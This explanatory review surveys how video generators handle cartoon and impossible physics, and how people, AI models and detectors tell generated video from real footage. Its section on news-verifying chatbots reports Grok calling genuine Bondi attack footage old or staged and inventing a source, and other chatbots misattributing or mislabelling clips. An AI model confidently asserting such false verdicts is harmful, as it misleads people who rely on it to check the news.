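Each g is the direction in which changing the model's parameters would reduce its error on the moving parts of a video. Training on the clip should improve the target motion if the directions for the clip and the target agree, and worsen it if they conflict, in which case the influence is negative.

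Clips with negative influence were mostly static, showed only camera movement, or were cartoons "whose simplified kinematics do not transfer". The paper gives examples but no count of the cartoons. A generator trained on the best 10% of the clips scored 47.6% on a measure of how much movement its videos contained, compared with 42.0% for one trained on all of them. People also preferred its motion more often than not. But this selection discarded 90% of the clips, so the gain can't be attributed to removing cartoons.

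Filtering training video can also make results worse, as it did in *V2V* (2025), a paper on event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of full frames. The researchers removed clips with computer graphics, subtitles or blur, expecting an improvement. They suspect that the filter made the remaining clips less varied. This is only weak evidence that cartoons are harmless, because the filter removed several things at once and the task was quite different.

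The cleanest comparison comes from *Game2World Engine*, in which Shen, Jin and Chen (2026) trained two copies of a video generator on the same 5,442 video game clips, but added health bars, maps and other interface elements to the clips for one copy. An automatic scorer gave that copy's videos a motion score of −0.367, compared with −0.298 for videos from the copy trained without the added elements, where higher is better.

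The scorer may explain much of this 0.069 gap. It also rated the motion in the training clips 0.060 lower when they had an interface, although the game underneath was identical. If the second copy learned to draw interfaces, its videos would score lower even if everything else moved just as well. So the experiment doesn't clearly show that overlays damage what a model learns about motion.

Developers sometimes acknowledge that they haven't tested how their filters affect the trained model. For example, *Building Pretraining Data for World Models* (2026), which describes a system for producing rendered training video, says its quality thresholds have not yet been calibrated against the resulting world model's performance.

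A direct test would be to train three copies of a model on equal amounts of video: one on live footage only, one on live footage with some cartoons mixed in, and one on that same mix with the cartoons labelled. Each copy would then continue filmed scenes like those Motamed and colleagues recorded. If the labels work as the tags did in the dancing study, they might remove much of the harm while letting the developer keep the cartoons.

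### What a filtered model may meet for the first time in use

Filtering changes how a model should interpret the few cartoons that get through. Suppose a filter reduces the share of animated clips in the invented example from 5% to 0.1%. When a ball hangs in the air in a photorealistic clip, an ideal predictor now assigns animation a probability of about 4% instead of 68%, so it is much less likely to switch to cartoon rules by mistake. But it also becomes worse at recognising cartoons, assigning a clip in outlined flat colour a 47% probability of being animated, down from 98%.

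A robot in a home will see televisions, tablets and picture books, and a self-driving car will pass buses with pictures of people on them, though a factory robot may never need to recognise a cartoon. If the developer has removed most clips with pictures inside them, the model may have had little chance to learn that a person on a screen can't step out into the room. Some examples probably remain, because a filter for inset video may not detect a television in the corner of a filmed living room. Nvidia doesn't report how many such scenes it kept.

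Many developers also start from a model that someone else has trained. PAN's developers removed heavily edited clips and screen recordings from its training video, yet they show the model continuing stylised scenes that don't look like photographs. Its video component started as Wan2.1, a general video generator, and may have learned about such scenes during Wan2.1's original training.

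## Animation and requests for impossible motion

To predict that a drawn ball will hang in the air and a filmed one will fall, a model has to recognise both as balls and then apply different rules to each. Researchers have tested recognition for longer than they have tested whether models apply different rules.

### Recognising the same thing in a photograph and a drawing

Image models trained only on photographs used to do badly with other kinds of picture. ImageNet-R, a test set from 2020, contains 30,000 cartoons, paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions of 200 kinds of object. A standard model of the time recognised about 38% of them. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned images from the internet and released in 2021, recognised about 89%, although the two models did equally well on ordinary photographs.

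OpenAI researchers then found single units in CLIP that responded to one subject in several media, which they called multimodal neurons. One unit responded to photographs of a person in a Spider-Man costume, to comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and to the written word "spider". This sharing can also cause mistakes. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

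A model can use the same concepts for different media and still represent which medium an image comes from. *VUDG* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) ran frames from 11 types of video through CLIP. The frames clustered fairly clearly by type, so CLIP seems to represent both what a picture shows and what kind of picture it is.

*VUDG* is mainly a test of video-language models, and it comes closest to a fair comparison between animation and live footage. Its clips show everyday activities, such as reading, cycling or feeding a pet, in each type of video. The models answered multiple-choice questions with six options:

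| Model | Cartoons | Video games | Virtual environments | Films and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 71% | 61% | 75% | 72% |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 70% | 64% | 74% | 67% |
| Video-CCAM-7B | 56% | 41% | 53% | 60% |

Cartoons were about as easy as films for the two better models. Video games were harder, but computer graphics alone can't explain this, because virtual environments are computer graphics too. All nine models that had to answer in their own words scored slightly lower on cartoons than on films, by 0.2 to 0.7 points out of ten.

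The clips are similar in subject but not matched, so some of these differences may come from the particular videos or questions. Wang and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-VL-7B to choose clips that showed the right activities. This probably excluded cartoons in which that model couldn't recognise the activity, which would make cartoons look easier than they are. No published study seems to have given video-language models the same events both filmed and drawn.

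The questions cover actions, objects, colours and the order of events. The results show that small models from 2025 could follow much of what happens in a cartoon, but not whether they predicted different events in cartoons than in real footage.

### Generating cartoon motion

A video generator has to produce movement, so its output gives more direct evidence of the rules it has learned. It may have learned from few cartoons. *MagicAnime* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that cartoons make up about 1% of OpenHumanVid, a large collection of training video. OpenHumanVid concentrates on people, so more general collections may contain more animation, unless the developer removes it, as Nvidia did.

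Xu and colleagues found that existing generators, when given cartoon images, often failed to produce large body movements, got colours wrong and lost facial features. Animal characters with human traits were the hardest to animate from speech, because the generators relied on components that detect human faces, and a cartoon bear's face is too different from a human's. These are problems with drawing a character consistently, so they don't show whether a generator has learned how cartoon characters move.

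The benchmark *AnimationBench* (April 2026) tests movement more directly. It starts from the twelve principles of animation that the Disney animators Ollie Johnston and Frank Thomas set out in 1981. It drops staging, timing, and the choice between drawing an action straight through or from key poses, because these depend on the director's intentions or describe a way of working. It also merges curved paths of motion and supporting actions into a general score for sensible motion.

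Each generator received starting images and prompts and made 360 videos. A video-language model answered questions about most of them, and software measured the rest. These are the results for four of the eight generators, out of 100:

| Principle | What the test looks for | Seedance 2.0 | Veo 3.1 | Wan2.2 | HunyuanVideo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | A preparatory movement, such as a crouch before a jump | 72 | 67 | 62 | 20 |
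| Follow-through | Hair or clothes that keep moving after the body stops | 63 | 53 | 63 | 32 |
| Slow in and slow out | Speed that rises gradually, peaks midway and falls gradually | 87 | 89 | 64 | 56 |
| Squash and stretch | A bouncing object that changes shape but keeps its apparent size | 80 | 66 | 51 | 31 |
| Exaggeration | An unusual event that the prompt describes | 87 | 90 | 62 | 21 |

Most of these tests reward movement that is also normal in real life. People crouch before they jump, and their hair keeps moving when they stop. Even squash and stretch, the most cartoonish principle on the list, has a test that a generator can largely pass with realistic motion:

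score = 0.7*S* + 0.3*D* if the object rebounds, and 0 if it does not

*S* measures how well the object keeps its area on the screen, and *D* measures how much its shape changes, both from 0 to 100. A perfectly rigid ball that bounced without changing size on the screen would have an *S* of 100 and a *D* of 0. It would score 70, higher than the average for six of the eight generators. Those averages include zeros for videos in which nothing rebounded, so a higher average may only mean that more objects bounced.

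The exaggeration test is more informative. One of its prompts asks for a gun barrel to go soft and dangle like a rope. The high scores of Veo and Seedance suggest that the best generators can produce impossible motion like this when the starting image is a cartoon.

Live-action video may still be slightly easier for generators than animation. *DramaChain Bench* (2026) had generators produce short dramas in both styles and scored six stages of the work automatically. Live action scored higher at five stages, by 0.08 to 0.22 points. The animated shots had better image quality but a less consistent style, and these larger differences offset each other in the overall scores.

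### Asking for outcomes that break physics

The exaggeration test rewards unusual events in cartoons. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven generators that produce video with sound. It used 268 prompts for events that follow physics and 53 for impossible events in settings such as a gym. One of the 53 asks for thunder before the lightning flash. Another asks for a cat that opens its mouth and barks like a dog, with the sound perfectly in time with its lips.

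Each generator made one clip per prompt, usually eight seconds long. The researchers wrote a list of yes-or-no statements for each prompt, and three trained annotators checked each clip against its list. A clip passed on physics only if a majority accepted every statement about the physics of the picture, the sound and the match between them. For the impossible prompts, these statements described the requested violation, so the storm clip could pass only if the thunder came first.

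| Generator | Prompts that follow physics | Prompts that break physics |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 66% | 21% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 34% | 19% |
| Veo 3.1 (fast version) | 22% | 11% |

There were only 53 impossible prompts, so the percentages in the last column represent 11, 10 and 6 clips. The four open-source generators passed fewer than 10% of the ordinary prompts, so Cui and colleagues did not analyse their results on the impossible ones.

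The failed clips are often physically plausible. One prompt described bounces that sounded like splashes on a dry gym floor. Seedance 2.0 produced the splashing sound but also covered the floor with a thin layer of water and showed a small splash at every bounce. Another prompt described a voice becoming clearer when the speaker closed a helmet's visor, but the voice in the clip became muffled, as it would in reality. A third described a voice sounding quieter and more muffled close to a microphone. Seedance 2.0 added the pops and bursts of breath that a real microphone picks up at that distance.

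Cui and colleagues conclude that Seedance 2.0 has a fairly strong bias toward realistic physics and can't override it when a prompt requires impossible motion. Seedance's results fit this explanation well, because it passed two-thirds of the ordinary prompts. The explanation is weaker for Veo, which failed 78% of the ordinary prompts and may have failed many of the impossible ones for the same reasons. The researchers also think that Kling and Veo have a weaker bias and don't follow the instructions either.

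The pass rates do not show how many failed clips contained the normal outcome. Cui and colleagues call this the predominant pattern and illustrate it with three clips. The two sets of prompts also weren't matched, so the impossible ones may be harder for other reasons, such as describing a more complicated relation between sound and picture.

A further experiment supports their explanation indirectly. The researchers took 195 prompts, removed the words that stated the physical outcome, and ran Seedance 2.0 again. Its pass rate changed by only three percentage points, which could easily be chance. Seedance 2.0 can apparently make a clock quieter inside a foam-lined box even when the prompt leaves that out. If the outcome comes mostly from the generator's training, stating a different outcome in the prompt may not be enough to change it.

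#### Other tests of impossible requests

Silent video gives similar results. Like Sora on IPV-Bench, all ten generators in *T2VPhysBench* (2025) scored poorly when asked to show events that break physical laws. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) found that generators often produced a more "reasonable" version of the scene rather than a failed attempt at the impossible one.

Tilak, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *BRITE*, examined which parts of a request video generators fail to follow. They gave 100 implausible prompts to each of five generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, and two people answered detailed questions about each video. The videos usually showed the right people, animals and objects, but often didn't show them doing what the prompt described. The sounds were often the right kind but out of sync with the picture.

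Some of these failures may have little to do with physics. In another part of *PhyWorldBench*, 12 generators succeeded 22% of the time when prompted for abrupt but physically possible changes, such as collisions or breaking objects, and 42% of the time when the same prompts were softened. Many impossible events are also abrupt, so a generator that tends to smooth out sudden changes would fail at them even if it had learned nothing about which events are possible.

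Researchers also disagree about what a failure means. *T2VPhysBench* argues that a model that understands physics should be able to break physical laws on request, and treats the low scores as a sign that the generators only match patterns. Cui and colleagues take Seedance's failures as a sign of strong physical expectations. These views are compatible if a generator has learned what normally happens but can't set that knowledge aside when it makes a video. An animator who knows how balls fall can still draw one that hangs in the air. The wet gym floor suggests that Seedance 2.0 has learned that splashes come with water, but not how to show a splash without it.

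### Copying the nearest example

An older experiment suggests why a generator might add the water. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained generators from scratch on simulated videos of simple coloured shapes, so they knew exactly what was in each generator's training data. In one task, a generator received three frames of a ball moving at constant speed and had to continue the video.

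When the ball's speed and size were within the range of the training videos, the average error in speed was 0.012, hardly more than the 0.010 that came from the measuring method. Outside that range, the error rose to 0.427. Training on more videos or using a larger model did not reliably reduce the error outside the range.

The generators had apparently not learned the rule that a ball keeps its speed. They seemed to copy the most similar training video instead. To find out which similarities mattered most, Kang and colleagues made properties compete. They trained a generator on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the opening frames of a blue ball. The ball turned into a blue square, and a red square turned into a red ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases, so colour took priority over shape. Tests of the other pairs gave a full order:

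colour > size > velocity > shape

When two properties conflicted, the generator kept the one further to the left and changed the other to fit a training video.

In another experiment, which is closer to the gym floor problem, the researchers trained a generator on slow balls and fast balls, with nothing in between. When they gave it a ball of medium speed, the ball tended to speed up or slow down until it resembled one of the two groups. When the gap between the groups was smaller, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly.

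Training videos probably contain many thuds on dry floors and many splashes on wet floors, but few splashes on dry floors. A generator asked for a splash on a dry floor could produce a more familiar combination by changing the sound or by making the floor wet, and Seedance 2.0 kept the splash and made the floor wet.

This is only an analogy, since the generators in the 2024 study were small, had no text or sound to follow, and produced only simple shapes. They could also learn to combine familiar things in new ways if their training was varied enough. In scenes with several colliding objects, training on 60 combinations instead of 6 reduced the share of implausible videos from 67% to 10% for combinations not in the training data. Training on more varied examples of impossible events might therefore help generators produce new ones.

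If current video generators still rely partly on the most similar training example, they could keep the rules of cartoons separate from those of real footage without representing cartoons as fiction. They would only need the two kinds of video to look different, so the separation would be less reliable for a realistic film with special effects or a 3D cartoon with detailed lighting.

### Which of the two errors researchers have measured

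A generator can fail to separate real physics from fictional physics. It can apply real physics to fiction, so that a ball falls when the prompt asked for it to hang in the air. It can also apply fictional physics to realistic scenes, so that a ball in an ordinary gym hangs in the air when nobody asked for that.

Researchers have roughly measured the first error by requesting impossible events, but the main experiment didn't compare cartoon scenes with realistic ones. Seedance 2.0 scored 87 for exaggeration in cartoons and passed only 21% of the physics-breaking prompts. The two tests used different events and graders, and the second also required the right sound, so the gap can't be attributed to style, even though it is what one would expect if the model applied looser rules to cartoons.

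No one seems to have measured the second error. There is good evidence that realistic scenes often go wrong, but not that cartoons are the cause. *PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generators in November on 245 everyday events, such as someone turning a switch and a lamp lighting up. Every caption stated the outcome. People checked each video against a list of what it should show and what would count as a violation.

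| Generator | Videos that matched the caption and were physically plausible |
|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | 44% |
| Veo 3.1 | 36% |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5, the best open-source generator | 15% |

A quarter of all the videos never showed the event. The share was 6% for Seedance 2.5 and 9% for Veo, but 20–45% for the open-source generators. Older scoring methods would give such videos high marks for physics, because a video in which nobody switches on the lamp can't show it lighting up wrongly. Chen and colleagues excluded these videos from the physics score.

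These figures also affect how to interpret a generator's failure to show an impossible event. An open-source generator that leaves out many ordinary events will leave out impossible ones too, whatever it has learned about physics. The same omission is better evidence of what a generator has learned about physics if that generator nearly always shows what the caption describes.

When the event did take place, the most common violation was an effect that was missing or came at the wrong time (24% of violations). In one video, the lights on a toy fire engine were already on before a finger reached the button. The second most common was an object appearing, vanishing, multiplying or jumping (20%). In another video, a small squirt of ketchup became a full bowl, and the spoon changed position in about a tenth of a second.

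Violations like these happen in cartoons and at the cuts in edited films, but a generator that loses track of objects would make the same mistakes without having learned them from either. Chen and colleagues classify the violations by type but don't trace them to particular training videos. The slow-falling balls in generated clips are just as hard to explain, because a generator could have learned that motion from slow-motion footage or from cartoons.

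One set of prompts could measure both errors. Researchers would describe the same events in a photorealistic and a cartoon style, and either request an impossible outcome or leave the outcome open. If a generator imposed real physics on fiction, the requested impossible events would often be missing even from the cartoons. If it applied fictional physics to realistic scenes, impossible events would appear in photorealistic videos even when the prompt left the outcome open. To find out whether cartoons in the training data were responsible, researchers would also have to run the prompts on generators trained with and without them.

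## Telling generated video from real footage

Seedance 2.0 covered a gym floor with water to match the splashing sound, which was contrary to the prompt but made the clip more believable. As generators get better at depicting ordinary events, fewer of their clips contain impossible events that reveal them as generated. Viewers then have to notice subtler flaws in the picture or sound, or find out where the clip came from.

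A useful test reports both how often viewers accept a generated clip as a recording and how often they dismiss a recording as generated.

### People and models judging the same clips

ASMR videos show close-ups of people tapping, brushing or cutting things, with soft, detailed sounds that many viewers find relaxing. They are hard to fake because textures fill the frame and every sound has to match a movement. For *VideoASMR-Bench*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,500 real clips from popular YouTube videos and made 2,235 counterparts with nine video generators. In the main test, a generator received the first frame of a real clip and a written description of the rest.

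Ten people judged a sample of the clips. Some were researchers who work on video generation, and others had no such expertise. They heard the sound if a clip had any, and nobody told them how many clips were generated. The models received eight frames from each clip and had to reason before they answered. Half the clips were real, so guessing would give 50%:

| Judge | Veo 3.1 Fast | Wan2.2 | Open-Sora 2 | HunyuanVideo | Average |
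|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 86% | 91% | 91% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 58% | 66% | 81% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 59% | 62% | 66% | 60.8% |
| GLM-4.5V | 55% | 55% | 66% | 61% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 55% | 57% | 57% | 55.8% |

People scored highest on videos from every generator and beat Gemini 3 Pro by 17 points on average, but they led by only three points on videos from Veo. That lead could easily be chance, because people's scores are all multiples of 1.25 points, so there may have been as few as 80 judgements per generator. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

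Some of the generated clips had flaws that people noticed at once. In one clip from Sora 2, a tomato kept its shape after someone sliced it, and in another the knife cut into the person's hand. The models often missed such flaws, much as they missed impossible events in other tests. Their scores fell when they received more than eight frames, so a lack of frames doesn't seem to explain the misses.

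Wang and colleagues suspect that Gemini models have particular trouble with Veo's videos because Google may have used the models to grade them during training. Gemini 3 Pro doesn't fit this explanation, since it did better on Veo's videos than on those from Wan2.2 or Open-Sora.

#### Models that accept almost everything

GPT-5 scored 55%, close to chance, because it judged almost every clip to be real. It accepted 98 of the 100 real clips and caught only 11 of the 99 clips from Veo.

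Suppose a test has 100 real clips and 100 generated ones. A model that accepts 98 of the real clips and catches 12 of the generated ones gets 110 of 200 right, or 55%. It is correct on 12 of the 14 clips it flags as generated, but it misses the other 88 generated clips.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to silent clips were even less informative. The model rejected 11% of the real clips and 16% of the Veo clips, so a rejection was only weak evidence that a clip was generated.

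Wang and colleagues do not report these two rates separately for people or for Gemini 3 Pro. They give F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of fakes caught, but people's F1 scores are too low to be consistent with their accuracies. That column must contain an error, so the accuracies are safer to use.

Another experiment suggests that some models can tell the clips apart better than their answers show. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B judged clips one at a time and reasoned first, it accepted every real clip but caught at most 6% of the fakes. When it saw a real clip and a fake together, it couldn't call both real. It had to pick the real one using whatever difference it had detected, and it was right 56–77% of the time.

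#### Watermarks and sound

Sora 2 puts a visible watermark on its videos. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 96% of the Sora clips as generated when they had the watermark, but 25% after it was removed. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% to 25%, and GPT-5's accuracy on the Sora part of the test fell from 95% to about 53%. The older GPT-4o identified almost none of the clips with or without the watermark.

This affects the overall scores. When Wang and colleagues added the watermarked Sora clips and clips from two more generators, GPT-5's average rose from 55.8% to 67.1%, while people's rose only from 87.5% to 89.1%. Clips from StepVideo, one of the added generators, were also easy for most of the models, and GPT-5 caught 89 of 99.

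A model that reads a watermark is using good evidence, but its score doesn't measure how well it can judge the scene itself.

Sound helped less, raising the accuracy of the two Gemini 2.5 models by about five points on average for clips from Veo and Sora. Sora 2 often added human speech to ASMR videos that should have had only the sounds of objects. The human judges heard such mistakes too, which may help explain why they did so well.

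### Why other studies find people much worse

In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI, computer graphics or video production. The 18 generated clips came from three techniques: text-to-video, image-to-video, and outpainting, which extends real footage beyond the edges of its frame. People judged 60% of all the clips correctly. They recognized 79% of the image-to-video clips as generated, but only 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of the text-to-video clips.

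A much larger study had a similar result. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, asked 973 American adults whether each of 18 silent clips was real or generated. The generated clips, made with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, showed everyday scenes, and each had a real counterpart on the same topic. People were right 62.5% of the time.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested volunteer students, about 118 by their estimate, on muted five-second clips of one person speaking in public. The students caught barely more than half of the fakes. These are the average results of the four studies:

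| Study | Clips | Real clips accepted | Generated clips caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Close-ups, with sound if available | – | – | 87.5% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature, silent | 64% | 57% | 60% |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes, silent | – | – | 62.5% |
| Shykula and colleagues | People speaking, silent | 76% | 53% | 64% |

The ASMR study is the exception, perhaps partly because of its ten judges. They included specialists who look at generated video professionally, and ten people are too few to represent viewers in general. But most of the students in *DF26* attended technical universities, so a technical education isn't enough by itself.

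Detection rates also vary widely by generator. In *DF26*, students caught 77% of the fakes from Grok Imagine 1.0 and 75% of those from Wan 2.6, but only 48% of those from Veo 3.1. They caught 25% of the fakes that LTX 2.3 generated from the first frame of a real video, and called real clips fake at nearly the same rate, 24%.

In *Synthetic Realities*, by contrast, image-to-video clips from an earlier LTX model were the easiest to detect. The study had only six clips per technique and mostly used a different generator for each technique, so it can't show that text-to-video is harder to detect in general. The two LTX results suggest that the particular generator and clips matter more than the technique.

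The generator doesn't fully explain the difference in scores, though. The judges in the ASMR study scored 81% on clips from Veo 3.1 Fast, while the students scored about 62% when their results on Veo 3.1 clips and real clips are averaged. A short, silent clip of a face gives viewers less to check than a close-up of someone cutting something, with sound.

In one comparison, Shykula and colleagues had the same students judge fully generated clips and muted five-second clips from two older-style collections, in the same sessions and under the same viewing conditions. Most fakes in the older-style collections alter or animate a face. The students caught 75% and 70% of the fakes in these collections, compared with 53% of the fully generated clips. They accepted similar shares of the real videos, which shows that they had not become less careful, so the newer fakes must have been harder to detect.

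#### Which way people lean

In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, people answered "AI" for 57% of the generated clips and 36% of the real ones, a little under half the time overall. These averages don't support the study's general conclusion that people are biased toward assuming videos are synthetic. The bias does appear for natural scenery, where people labeled about 52% of the real clips as AI.

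Xue and colleagues found almost no tendency to favor "real" or "fake". The students in *DF26* leaned toward "real" for the newer fakes, but their answers over a whole session, which included the easier collections, were split almost evenly.

Participants in Xue and colleagues' study predicted their number of correct answers accurately on average, but ranked themselves 12.8 percentile points too high compared with others. Those who were too certain about individual clips tended to call more clips human-made and were more willing to share them. People who rated their own AI literacy highly were also more likely to be overconfident, so self-rated literacy is a poor guide to actual skill.

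Looking harder may not help much either. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) recorded the eye movements of 40 people as they watched 40 real and 40 generated videos. Their gaze did not differ between real and generated videos, but they took in more of a video when they ended up calling it real.

#### Whether people still lead

The ASMR study suggests that people were better than the models of 2025 at telling generated video from real footage, at least for close-ups with sound. *GenVideoLens* (2026) also found that most video-language models scored below 65% on this task. That figure is close to the human averages for silent clips, but the studies used materials too different for a fair comparison.

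People do less well with news-like footage. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, gave nine video generators the first frames of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers caught 69% of the clips from open-source generators but 53% of those from commercial ones. They caught 41% of the clips from Seedance 2.0.

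The researchers then selected 633 fakes that had fooled all five reviewers. On a test that mixed these fakes with real clips, Gemini averaged about 55%, hardly better than guessing. Since the reviewers had caught none of these fakes, Gemini may have a very small advantage on the cases people find hardest.

So at the end of 2025, people were probably better than models at telling generated video from real footage in clips with enough to examine. No results yet seem to compare people with models from the second half of 2026. The newest generators have made the task harder for both people and models.

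### Detectors trained for the task

Developers also train detectors to recognise generated or manipulated video, and these can use faint statistical traces that no person sees. The LTX clips that students treated like real footage were among the easier ones for three detectors in *DF26*, which ranked a generated clip as more suspicious than a real one 80–84% of the time. Guessing would give 50% on this measure, called AUROC.

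Nine detectors trained on an older collection of altered faces scored 76–94% on material more like their training data, but only 44–70% when averaged over all the clips in *DF26*. A detector may learn the traces of the generators in its training data instead of something that all generated videos share.

Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection*, tested detectors on video from 31 generators. Seven of ten general video classifiers trained on clips from Open-Sora scored 100% on new clips from that generator. Across 20 open-source generators, the ten classifiers' average scores ranged from 66% to 84%. One classifier that scored 100% on Open-Sora scored 49% on clips from another generator, Wan2.1.

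More recent training data can help, depending on which generator it comes from. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector on clips from one generator at a time and tested it on different scenes. Training on HunyuanVideo clips raised the detector's average from 76% to 82%, while LTX clips lowered it to 72%.

Clips also change as people pass them around. When Liang and colleagues simulated this, the share of fakes caught by detectors built from video-language models fell from 46% to 1.4% on average. A detector that does well on clean files may therefore miss almost every fake that has spread through social media.

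These weaknesses also matter for training world models. The developers of Kairos use a detector to keep generated clips out of some stages of training, but such a detector may miss clips from generators it wasn't trained on. *GenWorld* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors failed on high-quality videos from world models such as Nvidia's Cosmos. A developer could therefore unknowingly train a world model on another world model's output.

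### Chatbots that verify the news

People now ask chatbots whether a video is real. In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested how well chatbots answer, using 20 Sora videos that each promoted a false news claim (Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026, *AI Fools Itself*). The analysts removed the watermarks with a free online tool and uploaded the videos both with and without watermarks. They asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated" about each video, for a total of 40 questions per chatbot for each version.

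| Chatbot | Fakes missed with watermark | Fakes missed without watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* presumes that NewsGuard tested Grok 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. NewsGuard counted a refusal to answer as a miss, which makes the results look slightly worse for a chatbot that answers that it can't tell. But Grok gave that answer in only 13% of tests, Gemini in 10% and ChatGPT in 2.5%, although OpenAI told NewsGuard that ChatGPT can't determine whether content is AI-generated.

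NewsGuard tested only fakes, so it did not measure how often real footage is mistaken for generated video. Its results are consistent with the ASMR study, in which GPT-5 also relied on watermarks and accepted most unmarked fakes as real.

Even a watermark didn't always help Grok. Shown a marked clip about fighter jets, it attributed the video to "Sora News", which doesn't exist.

#### True footage called old or staged

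On 14 December 2025, two gunmen attacked a Jewish event at Bondi Beach in Sydney and killed at least 15 people. A genuine, widely shared clip showed a passer-by, Ahmed al Ahmed, wrestling a gun from one of them. Grok called the clip "an old viral video of a man climbing a palm tree" and suggested that it might be staged, according to *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*, an AFP report in The Standard. *Misinformation exploits confusion, grief after Bondi attack*, from the Australian news agency AAP, confirms the palm-tree answer.

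Grok said other footage of the attack was from a cyclone that hit the Australian coast earlier that year, and corrected itself only after a user challenged the answer. TNX Africa's *Australia shooting*, a fuller version of the AFP story, adds that Grok also claimed without basis that a victim had staged his injuries.

These errors don't look like misreadings of the pixels, since a struggle over a gun looks little like tree trimming. EBU Spotlight's *The Bondi Beach terror attack* quotes more of the palm-tree answer, including the line "searches across sources show no verified location". Grok may have matched the clip to the wrong video or relied on text that other users had posted. It also seems to have treated a lack of confirmed sources as grounds for doubt, which is a bad rule for breaking news because genuine footage of a new event also lacks them at first.

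#### Errors in both directions

The British fact-checking organisation Full Fact found a wider range of mistakes in 2026. Its reporters put neutral questions about the claims they were checking to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models, and recorded 39 major errors in five months. Seventeen of the errors they recorded before publishing their own articles involved video:

| Error | Cases |
|---|---|
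| Wrong place, date or occasion | 9 |
| Generated video called real | 5 |
| Video game or television drama called real | 2 |
| Real footage called AI-generated | 1 |

Chatbots most often erred by linking a video to the wrong event. Grok and ChatGPT, for example, said a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv. ChatGPT also mistook a video game clip of a fighter jet for footage of Israeli missile defences, and a scene from an Egyptian television series for footage of a real soldier. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, said real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, and repeated the claim after Full Fact had published its article.

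Full Fact lists errors but not the number of correct answers, so we can't calculate an error rate from its cases. The cases also come from disputed claims, which are presumably harder than an average question about a video.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had accessed ChatGPT through a developer channel and had given it links to social media posts instead of the video files. The use of links is a serious reason to doubt that the errors were failures of vision, because a chatbot that receives only a link may never process the frames. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its website version consistently debunked the same claims. But Full Fact's own articles may have been available to that version by then, and several chatbots in the trial corrected their answers by citing those articles.

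The problem continued into the autumn, though the best-documented later case involves a photograph. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reports that in September Grok repeatedly called an altered picture from a White House dinner authentic. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Microsoft's Copilot answered that there was not enough evidence. One picture is not enough to show which chatbot is best, but the others rarely gave an answer like Copilot's in NewsGuard's test.

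### Judging by source instead of pixels

Most of the experiments gave people and models only the clip. Outside a laboratory, a viewer can also ask who recorded or made it, when and where, and what has happened to the file since.

Some false claims about video can be disproved only by tracing where the footage came from. After the Bondi attack, social media users shared a video of people chanting in Sydney and said it showed a reaction to the shooting. AAP's *Old footage misrepresented in post-Bondi shooting rally claim* traced it to a 2023 protest. The footage was real, so even a perfect detector of generated video would not have exposed the false claim.

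Professional fact-checkers combine both kinds of evidence. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Tesla Roadster Flying Off Building Roof* (2026) used an online detection tool and compared the clip with the official footage of the car, which showed something else. In Lead Stories' *FAKE Secretly Recorded Footage Shows Elon Musk Observing A Portal At SpaceX* (2026), the main clue was that the account that posted the video had published a similar clip with an AI label a day earlier.

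Checking where a story came from can also expose false claims about a real clip. A website gave the wrong name for the man who disarmed the Bondi attacker, and EBU Spotlight's fact-check showed that someone had registered the site's domain on the day of the shooting.

#### Marks inside the file

Developers can make it easier to check where a video came from by marking it as it is generated. According to the technology news site TechNewsWorld, OpenAI gives Sora videos a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, an industry-standard signature attached to the file. OpenAI also has internal search tools that can trace a video back to Sora. Google uses SynthID, an invisible mark designed to survive cropping and similar changes.

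A watermark is much stronger evidence that a video was generated than a missing watermark is that the video is real. Free tools can remove Sora's visible watermark, and another company's generator may never have added one. When NewsGuard asked about Gemini's failures on Sora videos, Google replied that it had announced verification only for content made with its own AI. In five tests with images from Google's own generator, Gemini recognised all of them as AI-generated, even after NewsGuard removed the visible watermark.

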